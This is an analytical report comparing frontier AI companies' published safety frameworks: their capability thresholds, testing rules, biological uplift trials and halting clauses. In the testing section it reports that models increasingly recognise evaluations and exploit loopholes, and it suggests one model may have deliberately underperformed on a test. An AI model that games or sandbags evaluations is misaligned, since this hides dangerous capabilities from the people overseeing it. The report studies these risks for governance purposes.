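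Organizations that track these frameworks have disagreed about whether a company has published one. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) recorded Z.ai's framework as published, with implementation in progress. A month later, METR listed Z.ai among the companies without a framework, and the institute did the same in July 2026. Either the institute's first entry was a mistake or it changed its mind about what counts.

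Some companies have published more than one document that could count as their framework. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and "catastrophic risk" means different things in the two. The compliance document uses figures from legislation, such as more than fifty deaths or a billion dollars of damage from one incident. In the Responsible Scaling Policy, the phrase refers to the most extreme harms, such as threats to human existence. Readers therefore have to check which document a promise about catastrophic risk is in.

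The Seoul text suggests a stricter standard than having a suitable document. If a framework is supposed to show how a company has met the other commitments, it should contain thresholds, an explanation of safeguards, and a process for when those safeguards fall short. METR's December 2025 comparison allows a rough check. It defined nine elements in a sentence or two each, recorded which frameworks contained them, and quoted the passages. The table below gives its counts, with the frameworks that lack each element on the right.

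| Element | Frameworks with it | Frameworks without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | None |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Tests that bring out a model's full capabilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
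| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Accountability | 12 | None |
| Procedure for updating the framework | 12 | None |

A gap in this table can be consistent with the Seoul commitments. A company without capability thresholds, for example, may have used another measure, which the commitments allow. The gaps on halting are harder to excuse because every signatory promised to set out a process for models whose risks reach the company's thresholds. Cohere's is the only one of the twelve frameworks that sets no condition for halting either deployment or development.

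METR codes whether a framework includes an element, not how strong the commitment is, so very different promises count equally. For example, the frameworks of Cohere, Nvidia, G42, Google DeepMind and Meta all count as covering the security of model weights. Cohere lists controls that many technology companies would have, such as multifactor authentication and rewards for reporting bugs. Nvidia will initially limit access to the weights to essential staff. G42's highest security level should withstand state-backed thieves. Google DeepMind recommends a similarly high level for models that could fully automate its research teams, but adds that the whole field must adopt it. Meta promises to protect its most dangerous models as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable".

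The entry for xAI under capability thresholds is also generous. The company will deploy a model only if it answers fewer than one in twenty of a set of restricted questions on biology and chemistry. The test is exact, and anyone with the questions could check the result. But it measures how often the model refuses, which depends on the safeguards, so a very capable model could pass.

Several frameworks have changed since METR made the table. METR's index now lists version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy. Google DeepMind revised its framework in April 2026, and Meta published its second, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, the same month. The rows on halting need the most caution, because the Future of Life Institute judged in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause.

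### How far Cohere and Nvidia differ from the rest

Cohere deliberately focused on malware, insecure code and discriminatory outputs. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that the company excluded some dangers that other companies worry about, namely radiological and nuclear risks and models that copy themselves. Cohere found the studies of how likely these are to cause real harm too immature and often unclear about how the harm would happen.

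Cohere was open about this view when it signed. In the government's announcement, its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, named disinformation, data security and bias as among the most pressing concerns. He added that companies should consider all possible risks but put most effort into those most likely to cause problems. Since the commitments do not define "severe", Cohere can argue that it has followed them. In Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's terms, this is a dispute over application, because Cohere accepts that it should publish a framework for severe risks but disagrees about which risks are severe.

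Cohere's reading would leave little to distinguish a frontier safety framework from an ordinary policy on product security and fairness. Many software companies already have such policies and would probably not have needed an international summit to adopt them. However, Cohere openly gave a reason, its doubts about the evidence, while several other companies leave out whole categories of risk without explaining why.

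Nvidia's framework is closer to the others in the risks it covers. These include cyberattacks, manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Nvidia adds large-scale unlawful discrimination. The main difference is its risk score, which depends on a model's capabilities, its intended use and how independently it can act. This may suit a company whose models go into many different products, but it makes it harder to tell in advance which models would require which response. METR counts five of the nine elements in Nvidia's framework and five in Naver's, so Nvidia's and Cohere's are not the only frameworks that depart from the common pattern.

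### How complete the frameworks are

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Lily Stelling and five colleagues at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, grades the same twelve companies in far more detail. The researchers took their standard from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and turned it into 65 criteria in four groups of equal weight: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept in each area, as a number or as a described scenario.

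A framework could receive 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent for each criterion. Zero meant the company had not mentioned the matter, 50 that it had covered it moderately well but with important gaps, and 100 that it had met the highest possible standard. A phrase like "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more then reviewed everything for consistency. The researchers published a reason and supporting quotations for all 780 scores.

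The overall scores are low. Anthropic received 34 percent, Cohere received 8, and the median was 18. The following table lists these scores alongside the number of METR's elements in each framework.

| Company | METR's elements, out of 9 | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% |
| G42 | 9 | 24% |
| Meta | 9 | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18% |
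| Amazon | 8 | 18% |
| xAI | 6 | 16% |
| Nvidia | 5 | 16% |
| Magic | 7 | 11% |
| Naver | 5 | 10% |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% |

The two measures rank the frameworks in a fairly similar order, which is somewhat reassuring because different people produced them with different methods. But among the six frameworks that contain everything on METR's list, the highest score is almost double the lowest. Microsoft's framework has all nine elements but gets only the median score. It scores lowest on identifying risks, at 7 percent, and highest on treating them, at 28 percent.

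The researchers also calculated what an imaginary company would score if it copied the highest-scoring practice among the twelve on every criterion. With the same weights, it would score 54 percent, three times the median. Better frameworks are possible at this stage, because each of these practices is already in a real one, although a small company might struggle to adopt them all.

The gap between the best existing practices and the typical company was widest in governance, where a company that combined those practices would score 75 percent and the median score was 20 percent. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive role like that of a chief risk officer, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. These arrangements are common in other industries and require no advances in AI science. In risk analysis and evaluation, combining the best practices would score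 only 39 percent, so companies had much less to learn from one another.

Nuclear power and aviation developed their methods over decades, often after accidents, so a low score against their standard is unsurprising in an industry whose first framework dates from 2023. The researchers acknowledge that they deliberately chose a demanding standard. Their scores are therefore better for comparing companies than for deciding whether any one framework is good enough.

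A more important limit is that the study grades documents, not conduct. A company would do well if it wrote down excellent promises and ignored them, and careful internal practices would not save a company with a short framework from doing badly. As an example of a broken promise, the study cites xAI, which had committed to share its evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them.

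The study also cannot show whether the practices in a framework would work. A company could earn credit for defining thresholds even if it set them too high to catch a dangerous model. The scores also depend on judgment, and other graders have reached different results. Meta and Google DeepMind score almost the same here, but the website AI Lab Watch, which also considers matters such as published research, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which finished third. The researchers disclose this, and readers can check their reasoning, but it would have been better to have independent graders score G42.

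The study sets no minimum score for a document to count as a framework. The researchers say that all twelve companies fulfilled their commitment to publish, including Cohere, which scored 8 percent. If graders this strict accept a document this thin as compliance, the duty to publish requires very little of a framework's content.

### What happens when a company does not publish

By Jurkovich's test, the best evidence of a norm is disapproval of those who break it. METR's index lists the signatories without a framework, but its tone is neutral and it does not endorse the documents it includes. The Future of Life Institute is openly critical. It gave Mistral and DeepSeek an F on safety frameworks and Z.ai and Alibaba a D-minus, and it attributed the slightly better grades largely to the rules those two companies face in China. It told all four companies to publish a framework. Publishing one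 did not protect a company from criticism, since xAI has a framework and still received a D.

The institute's criticism of DeepSeek and Alibaba is stronger evidence, because neither company made the promise in Seoul. It suggests that the institute expects a framework from any developer of highly capable models, whether or not the developer has promised one.

Those critics are researchers and campaigners, and companies may not share their expectation. In Seoul, Amazon's general counsel, David Zapolsky, described the commitments as in many ways the culmination of years of work to establish global norms, but a signatory's praise for its own promise is weak evidence that companies expect each other to publish. It would be stronger evidence if Amazon or another developer criticised Mistral for failing to publish, or refused to work with it until it did.

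Some of the evidence will become harder to interpret as governments adopt their own rules. Mistral has signed the European Union's code of practice, under which developers supply a framework to regulators, so it may have one that the public cannot see. In California, SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework, so a company that publishes one there may accept the norm or may only be obeying the law.

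## Does it require them to test for dangerous capabilities?

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to assess their models' risks, but the text left most of the choice of tests to them. Their frameworks should have supplied the detail. Most of the twelve in METR's December 2025 comparison do have clauses on when to test and on bringing out a model's full capabilities, so a written expectation to test is common. It is harder to find out how much testing would be too little and which results would count as dangerous.

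### Which dangers the tests cover

Every framework except Cohere's names biological or chemical weapons, ten name cyberattacks, and six name automated AI research. G42 starts with two dangers, biological threats and cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's longer list includes manipulation of people and misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend).

Anthropic has changed its list since METR's count. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated 8 July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned models in positions where they could do lasting damage, and one concerns automated research. The thresholds omit radiological and nuclear weapons, which an earlier version covered, and cyberattacks. Anthropic once described cyberattacks as a possible serious risk for which it could not yet set a threshold, but it dropped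 the category in February 2026.

A company can examine a danger closely without having promised to act on what it finds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares how two models from April 2026 performed on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts. OpenAI classed the model as High for cyber risk, added safeguards and published the results. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts when the UK's AI Security Institute tested it, and would have counted as High under OpenAI's definition. Anthropic also tests for cyber capabilities, but its framework had no cyber threshold for the model to cross.

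Few companies promise to look for risks beyond those on their own lists. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores most of them near zero for commitments to identify risks that nobody has yet described. Testing for a known danger can be routine, but looking for an unknown one means paying skilled people to explore a model without a clear target, and it is difficult to write a rule for when they have done enough.

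### How often the companies test, and how hard they try

Anthropic's first framework set figures for how often to test, how much effort to put into testing and how large a safety margin to keep. The company has since loosened or removed them, as the changelog in its current policy shows.

| Rule | September 2023 | October 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Fourfold growth in effective compute, or three months of improvements after training | Fourfold growth, or six months of improvements | A public Risk Report every three to six months |
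| Choice of tests | Tests specified in advance, with the board's approval | Whatever evidence shows that a model is far enough from a threshold | No tests specified in advance |
| Effort | 1 percent of compute for bringing out capabilities | As much as likely attackers would make | "Significant effort" |
| Safety margin | Sixfold | An informal estimate of what further progress would add | None stated |

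"Effective compute" is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. A company that uses three times as much computing power, with algorithms three times as efficient, has increased its effective compute ninefold.

Anthropic says it made these changes because testing every three months had its teams running tests when they could have been improving them. It also says that its most accurate tests changed too often for advance board approval to be practical, and that the science was too immature to justify an exact margin. Any company that wrote its rules in 2023 could plausibly have had these problems. But the changes also gave Anthropic more freedom, so its stated reasons are not enough to show whether it learned from experience or wanted fewer constraints.

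Outsiders have lost less than the table suggests, because they could not see a model's effective compute and so could not have known when the fourfold rule required a test. They can see whether a Risk Report appears within six months. Each report must include test results for every model Anthropic has released and for certain models that only its staff use. Anthropic also promises a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those already analysed, although it decides what "significantly" means. Its employees and board probably lost more, since they could see the compute figures and could have used them to argue for a delay.

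Anthropic's 2024 standard called for testers to match the effort of likely attackers, which directly addressed the problem that unskilled testing can make a model look weaker than it is. The standard was vaguer than the 1 percent rule but arguably closer to that rule's purpose.

Greater effort may not help if a model can recognise a test. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists, among other limitations, the possibilities that the company's models have stronger hidden capabilities and that they recognise tests more often than it believes. Rules about how often or how hard to test cannot solve this, because a company could follow them exactly and still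 get a false result.

### Who checks the results

At Anthropic, staff write the risk assessment, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether it is adequate. They then send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. At least 200 employees receive the full report.

Anthropic must arrange an outside review of a report in two situations. The first is when the trust requests one, which it has been able to do since April 2026. The second is when the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed the threshold for automated research, and the public version omits so much that a reader could not judge its conclusions. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, they see an almost complete report, and they can publish their disagreements. A separate outside review, about once a year, covers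 only whether the company followed its procedures.

Whether outside review is compulsory can depend on the word "model", as an announcement in November 2026 showed. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met the threshold for automated research. It based this on the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, the company had published test results for a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it did not think had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". As Zinner notes, both statements can be true. But if no existing model has crossed the threshold, no existing model is "highly capable", and on a literal reading the announcement does not make outside review compulsory.

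Outsiders have reviewed Anthropic's work anyway. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the methodology of a risk report but agreed that the risk was low. The August report also includes Claude's review of its misalignment assessment, but Claude is Anthropic's own model, so this is hard to count as an independent check.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for more than his company's own framework requires. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* describes his late November 2026 proposal that government agencies or licensed outside organisations should carry out mandatory tests. Under the present arrangement, a company that tests poorly is also best placed to conceal it.

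### Whether results appear before release

Publishing the analysis before release would let outsiders object while they could still make a difference. Anthropic's framework does not require this. The analysis of a much more capable model is due at release, and the framework allows 30 days for the analysis of a model that only Anthropic's staff use.

Some companies have released models to the public before publishing test results. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, describing it as experimental, and published a model card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 without one. Neither case proves that the company failed to test its model, and Google may have had full results from the start.

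### How four companies define a biological or chemical danger

A test result has consequences under a framework only if it can show that a model has crossed a threshold. Thresholds for biological and chemical weapons are the best ones for comparing companies, since nearly all companies cover this danger. Most of these thresholds are about "uplift", which is how much a model improves a person's chances of success. Measuring uplift requires specifying a type of person, an amount of improvement and a baseline for comparison.

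The table uses Anthropic's wording from July 2026, OpenAI's from April 2025, Google DeepMind's from September 2025 (before its April 2026 revision) and Microsoft's as METR quoted it in December 2025.

| Threshold | Whose ability? | By how much? | Against which baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | "Significantly help" them make or obtain, and use, a weapon that could cause a catastrophe | None stated |
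| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-funded team with recent PhDs | Replace one of the few hundred leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit | The best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, High | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful" assistance with known threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or a model working without people | Enable a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole production process | None stated |
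| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | People with low to medium resources | Enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | No generative AI |
| Microsoft, High | PhD-level experts, or people with a science education | "Meaningful uplift" towards a new threat for experts, or a known one for the others | None stated |
| Microsoft, Critical | PhD-level experts, or people with low skills | "Meaningful uplift" towards a highly dangerous new threat for experts, or significantly lower barriers to a known one for the others | None stated |

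The companies' concerns are more alike than their labels. The same science graduate is a "novice" in OpenAI's framework, has a "basic technical background" in Anthropic's and is "medium-skilled" in Microsoft's. All three companies worry about a model that would help this person make a known weapon. Anterola and colleagues find a similar overlap between the lower thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, though they warn that the overlap is in the wording. The upper thresholds are harder to compare, and Google DeepMind has only one level for these weapons.

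The baseline can change the answer considerably. Suppose a company releases three models, each of which makes a novice 1.3 times as likely to succeed as the one before. If the company compares each model with its predecessor, it will find a modest increase every time. But the novice's chances will have more than doubled since before the first release (1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 is about 2.2). A fixed baseline date, like OpenAI's 2021, prevents danger from building up unnoticed, but it becomes harder to use over time because testers have to work out what someone could have done with tools that nobody uses any more.

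Google DeepMind's threshold depends on harm, while the others mostly depend on what a model can help someone do. Expected harm also depends on how many people would attempt an attack and how much damage a successful one would cause. Two analysts could therefore agree on a model's abilities but disagree about whether it had crossed DeepMind's threshold.

None of these definitions gives a figure for the required increase in success. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored all twelve companies below 25 percent for defining how much risk they would accept, and found that many thresholds used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition.

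### What counts as "meaningful uplift"?

A randomized trial can serve as a test case for these definitions. In February 2026, Hong and co-authors reported on 153 novices who attempted a series of laboratory tasks, some using mid-2025 AI models and some working without AI. Of those with AI, 5.2 percent completed the series, compared with 6.6 percent of those without.

These percentages are consistent with four successes among 77 people and five among 76. One more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost equal, so the result does not show that AI made people worse at the work. It also provides very little information about whether AI had a moderate effect in either direction.

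The researchers also used more of the data to estimate the effect on a typical single task. Their best estimate was that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. Whether the result shows "meaningful uplift" depends on how the term is defined.

| If "meaningful" means success is at least... | Does the best estimate reach it? | Does the range settle the question? |
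|---|---|---|
| Slightly more likely (above 1) | Yes | No, because AI may have had no effect or a negative one |
| 1.5 times as likely | No, but it is close | No |
| Twice as likely | No | No, because the range extends to 2.62 |
| Three times as likely | No | Yes, the effect is probably smaller |

The trial did not demonstrate any uplift, but it also did not rule out a doubling. A company could truthfully cite the first finding and a critic the second, and no framework in the comparison specifies which should prevail.

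An increase that seems small for a single task could be large for a whole project. If a project had three tasks in a row and AI made each 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole project would become about 2.7 times as likely to succeed. The trial's figures for the complete series do not show such an effect, but there were only about nine successes in total, probably too few to reveal one.

A larger trial would help with part of this. If 6.6 percent of people succeed without AI, researchers would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as Hong and co-authors had, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling. But even with a very precise estimate of 1.4, a company could still decide for itself whether 1.4 was meaningful.

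### Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity"

Anthropic came to a similar conclusion about its own tests when it revised its framework in February 2026. It admitted that thresholds set in advance had been far more ambiguous than it expected, and described biological risk as a "zone of ambiguity" (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results were not enough to argue strongly that it was high. A large laboratory trial that the company supported also gave an ambiguous result, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

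In smaller trials, Anthropic measured how much its models helped people write plans. According to Anterola and colleagues, the company had decided beforehand to treat a doubling of scores as a signal. Claude Opus 4 multiplied scores by 1.82, and Claude Opus 4.5 multiplied them by 1.97. The company then judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the company reported no range of uncertainty, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 may be noise. The apparent decline may also be noise, or Opus 4.6 may have recognised the test and deliberately underperformed.

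Anthropic applied the safeguards for its lower threshold anyway, as a precaution, but it acknowledges that a company has a weak case for asking competitors or governments to act if it cannot show that its model is dangerous.

The upper threshold caused a different problem. In April 2026, it covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, make weapons far more destructive than the COVID-19 pandemic. Anthropic acknowledged in its report on Claude Opus 4.7 that, if this wording was read literally, many existing models already gave such significant help. But it concluded that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold, because the literal reading did not match the danger it had in mind. It changed the wording in May.

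Anthropic rewrote the threshold after finding that a model met its wording and deciding that the wording was wrong, so some suspicion is reasonable. The new version is harder to reach in that the model must stand in for a rare specialist, but it also covers weapons only as destructive as COVID-19, where the old version required far worse. It is also more specific about the team and the baseline. Anthropic disclosed the problem itself, so outsiders can at least compare the two versions. They would have better grounds for complaint if the company kept revising its thresholds whenever a model came close to one.

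### A common threshold

If companies cannot say exactly where their thresholds lie, they can all claim to meet similar commitments while applying different standards. Anterola and colleagues therefore proposed a shared minimum threshold in July 2026, which all companies would measure the same way. Each company could still set stricter thresholds.

For cyberattacks, they calculate expected harm by multiplying the number of attempts in a year by the chance of success and the harm from each success, then compare the totals with and without AI. Their central estimate is that public access to a highly capable model would add about 68 billion dollars of harm a year. This far exceeds the one-billion-dollar benchmark they take from California's law, although the law applies that figure to a single incident. But the estimate depends on several inputs the researchers chose themselves, and it leaves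 out the help AI gives defenders.

Their proposed trigger is simpler and does not depend on these sums. A model would cross the minimum threshold if it completed the simulated network attack at least once within a fixed computing budget. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would both have crossed it, and a third party could repeat the test. A single pass mark can still mislead, because a model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten on average has about a 35 percent chance of failing ten times in a row. The rule would therefore also need to fix the number of attempts.

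The researchers could not set a minimum for biological weapons because no existing test meets all three of their conditions: current models have not already mastered it, experts across the field accept it, and it covers the whole process from planning to use. Models have already mastered some of the written question sets, and such questions do not measure the access to materials and practical skills that the later stages require. Anthropic's uplift trials come closest to covering the whole process, but only Anthropic runs them and outsiders cannot replicate them. There is also no record of successful modern attacks that could be used to correct a mistaken estimate. The researchers conclude that improving the evidence is more urgent than improving the wording.

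A numerical threshold still requires such evidence. For automated research, the proposal uses the rate of AI progress. Anthropic already has a similar threshold, which includes a doubling of that rate, so that one year brings two years' progress at the earlier pace, if automation is a plausible cause. This is much more exact than "meaningful uplift", but the company has to estimate how fast AI would have advanced without help from AI, which nobody can observe. Anthropic revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July, and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

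### The case against early precision

Companies have a serious argument for keeping their thresholds loose. If a framework had set a pass mark on biology questions in 2023, newer models would have exceeded it without necessarily being much more useful in a laboratory. The company would then have to apply costly safeguards without good reason or abandon its own rule. A fixed test could also miss a danger nobody had foreseen when the company chose it. Anthropic gave both reasons for dropping tests specified in advance, and Microsoft defends its qualitative thresholds as more flexible while risk assessment is still developing.

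A precise measure can also lead a company to work toward the wrong target. For example, xAI might meet its limit on answers to restricted questions simply by training its model to refuse them.

OpenAI's cyber threshold offers some support for this view. It has no numerical cutoff, but it was clear enough for the company to classify GPT-5.5 and respond. Anthropic's lack of any cyber threshold was a bigger problem in April 2026 than vague wording would have been.

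But the argument only justifies replacing tests as they become outdated, not waiting for the results before deciding what they mean. Anthropic chose a doubling as its signal before it ran its uplift trials, so it could not simply call the result of 1.97, just short of that, small. Before every major round of testing, a developer could publicly name the test, the baseline and the result that would count as crossing the threshold, and it could choose different ones for the next round. Anthropic's current framework does not require this.

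## Does it require them to stop when safeguards are inadequate?

Most frameworks commit the company to halting deployment or development if it cannot provide the safeguards a capability threshold requires. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks it reviewed and for halting development in eight, so a duty to stop seems to have spread widely. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave none of the same companies a score above 50 percent for committing to pause when safeguards fall short, and it gave most of them 25 percent or less.

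### What eight companies have promised to stop

A company usually loses less by halting release than by halting development. If it holds back a finished model, it loses sales, but its researchers can keep using the model and start on the next one. If it halts development, it also gives up what it would have learned from a larger model, and its competitors gain on it every month. But only a halt in development deals with dangers that arise before release, such as the theft of a new model's weights.

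OpenAI's clauses may soon change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting its framework because the text, most of it from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. But the April 2025 text still seems to be in force, since no rewritten version seems to have appeared by late November and OpenAI went on using the existing levels. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI gave the same rating to a model it released to a small group of vetted customers on 5 November.

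The table below applies the six questions to eight companies. It uses the latest frameworks for Anthropic and OpenAI, and the 2025 versions that METR compared for the rest. Google DeepMind and Meta have since revised their frameworks, so their rows may overstate what the two companies now promise.

| Who is bound? | To stop what? | On what trigger? | Who decides? | With what exceptions? | How could an outsider check? |
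|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Development and deployment | It has or will soon have a model that can automate AI research, and either it is clearly ahead or all its close competitors have strong safety measures | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | If it was ahead, the duty ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead | Public Risk Reports, some with outside review |
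| OpenAI (April 2025) | Deployment at the High level, and also development at the Critical level | Safeguards do not sufficiently reduce the risk | Company leaders, whom the board can overrule | It may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a similar model without them | System cards, and a public statement if it uses the exception |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Deployment and development | A model reaches a critical capability level without adequate safeguards | An internal governance body | The highest security levels depend on adoption across the field | What the company publishes about each model |
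| Meta (2025) | Release at the high level, development at the critical level | The model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and Meta cannot reduce the risk | Meta | A danger that other tools already create may not count | What the company publishes about each model |
| Microsoft (2025) | Development and deployment | It finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce | Executive officers | None in the clause itself | What the company publishes about each model |
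| G42 (2025) | Deployment, or further development of capabilities | It cannot reach the necessary level of deployment safeguards, or of security | G42 | None in the clause itself | What the company publishes about each model |
| Amazon (2025) | Public release | A model crosses a threshold without appropriate safeguards | Amazon | Training and internal use are not covered | What the company publishes about each model |
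| xAI (2025) | Deployment | The model answers one in twenty or more of a set of restricted questions | xAI | The framework describes procedures that xAI "may utilize" | Anyone with the questions could repeat the test |

All eight companies judge for themselves whether they have to stop. Their triggers mostly combine a fact about the model with a judgment about safeguards, and don't specify how to make that judgment. G42's clause at least specifies a particular response to each failure.

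OpenAI's framework sets an unusually clear duty to halt further development at its Critical level until the company has specified which safeguards would be good enough. An outsider could check whether OpenAI had written such a standard much more easily than whether its safeguards were "sufficient". The duty is less protective once a standard exists, because OpenAI decides how strict to make it.

Several of these clauses do not clearly cover the period when a company's staff use a model before the public can. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a process that would cover it, in which a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees and another before release. The company's Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board "may" take part in these decisions, so their involvement is not guaranteed. OpenAI published this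 process in a November 2026 post and could presumably change it without revising its framework.

### How METR and SaferAI can both be right

METR asks whether a framework commits a company to halt if dangerous capabilities emerge before the appropriate safeguards are ready. Microsoft's does, because the company promises to pause if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce. METR does not ask how anyone would recognise such a risk.

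*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* looks for measurements of both the danger and the safeguards, with a set level for each. If the danger passes its level before the safeguards reach theirs, the company must pause until they do. For example, a company could state that once a model completes a specified simulated cyberattack, its filters must block 99 percent of misuse attempts. If they blocked only 97 percent, the company would have to pause, and anyone who saw the results could tell. No clause in the table is this exact about safeguards.

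A framework can count as having a halting clause in METR's comparison and still score 25 or 50 percent in this study, because even a 50 percent score allows for important gaps. The study also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and that it was often unclear who made the final decision or could veto it.

So companies widely adopted a written duty to stop, but few stated it precisely enough for anyone to show a breach. METR's count also would not show a large change in a company's promises. Anthropic rewrote its halting clauses in February 2026 to depend on its competitors, but the clauses still set conditions for halting both development and deployment. By METR's definition, the new framework would probably count in both columns, as the old one did.

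### When competitors' risks become an exception

Some companies include marginal-risk clauses, which let them do less if others are already creating a similar danger. The clauses have a reasonable starting point, because if attackers can get the same help from another company's model, withdrawing a model may mean giving up a lot to protect almost nobody.

OpenAI's clause is the most explicit of the eight. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are stronger. These conditions do restrict OpenAI, and an outsider could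 check whether it had made the announcement. But if the other developer has no safeguards, the duty to keep stronger ones might require little.

Meta made the comparison part of the threshold itself. Its 2025 framework, as quoted by METR, measures how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Another company's release could therefore keep a Meta model below the threshold, without Meta having to use or announce an exception. Microsoft similarly considers how much a model adds to existing tools, including models whose weights anyone can download.

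Google DeepMind and OpenAI define their biological thresholds against fixed baselines, so a competitor's new model cannot change whether a model crosses either threshold. OpenAI may still use its exception afterwards, but it must say so publicly, whereas a company with a moving baseline can reach the same outcome without telling anyone.

The problem with the marginal risk argument is that every company can make it at once. If five companies have models that could each help the same attackers, withdrawing one model would hardly reduce the danger, because the attackers would use another. Each company can then truthfully report that its own marginal risk is close to zero, even though together they created all of the danger. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that several companies measured risk against their competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across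 the industry over time.

### Who can accept the risk that remains

Every safeguard leaves some risk, so someone has to decide how much is acceptable. Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or someone he appoints makes the final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. The board can reverse that decision. At Microsoft, executive officers decide whether the benefits of deploying a model outweigh the remaining risk.

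This power can make a halting clause circular. The company must stop if its safeguards are inadequate, but the safeguards count as adequate if its leaders accept the remaining risk. Leaders who wanted to go ahead could therefore comply with the clause by accepting that risk. The clause would not require them to make that decision carefully and in good faith, though they might.

A company could avoid this by stating in advance how much risk it would accept. According to the SaferAI study, a company that doesn't state a limit still sets one through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders have trouble seeing it. If the limit were explicit, outsiders could also tell if the company later raised it.

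Anthropic's current framework relies more on procedure. Each Risk Report must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. If Anthropic finds that AI systems like its own create a high level of risk across the industry, and it uses marginal risk to justify continuing, it must also describe how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how this comparison affected its assessment, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation.

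If marginal risk plays a "major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. This is a stronger check than an announcement after the fact, because people outside the executive team could refuse to approve it. The framework does not specify who decides whether the role is major.

### Anthropic's promise from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's first framework, from September 2023, committed the company to pause training or delay deployment whenever it became able to build more powerful models before it could meet the safety standards for them. The one exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic might then loosen the rules substantially, but only in consultation with governments, and it would publish its reasons as far as it could.

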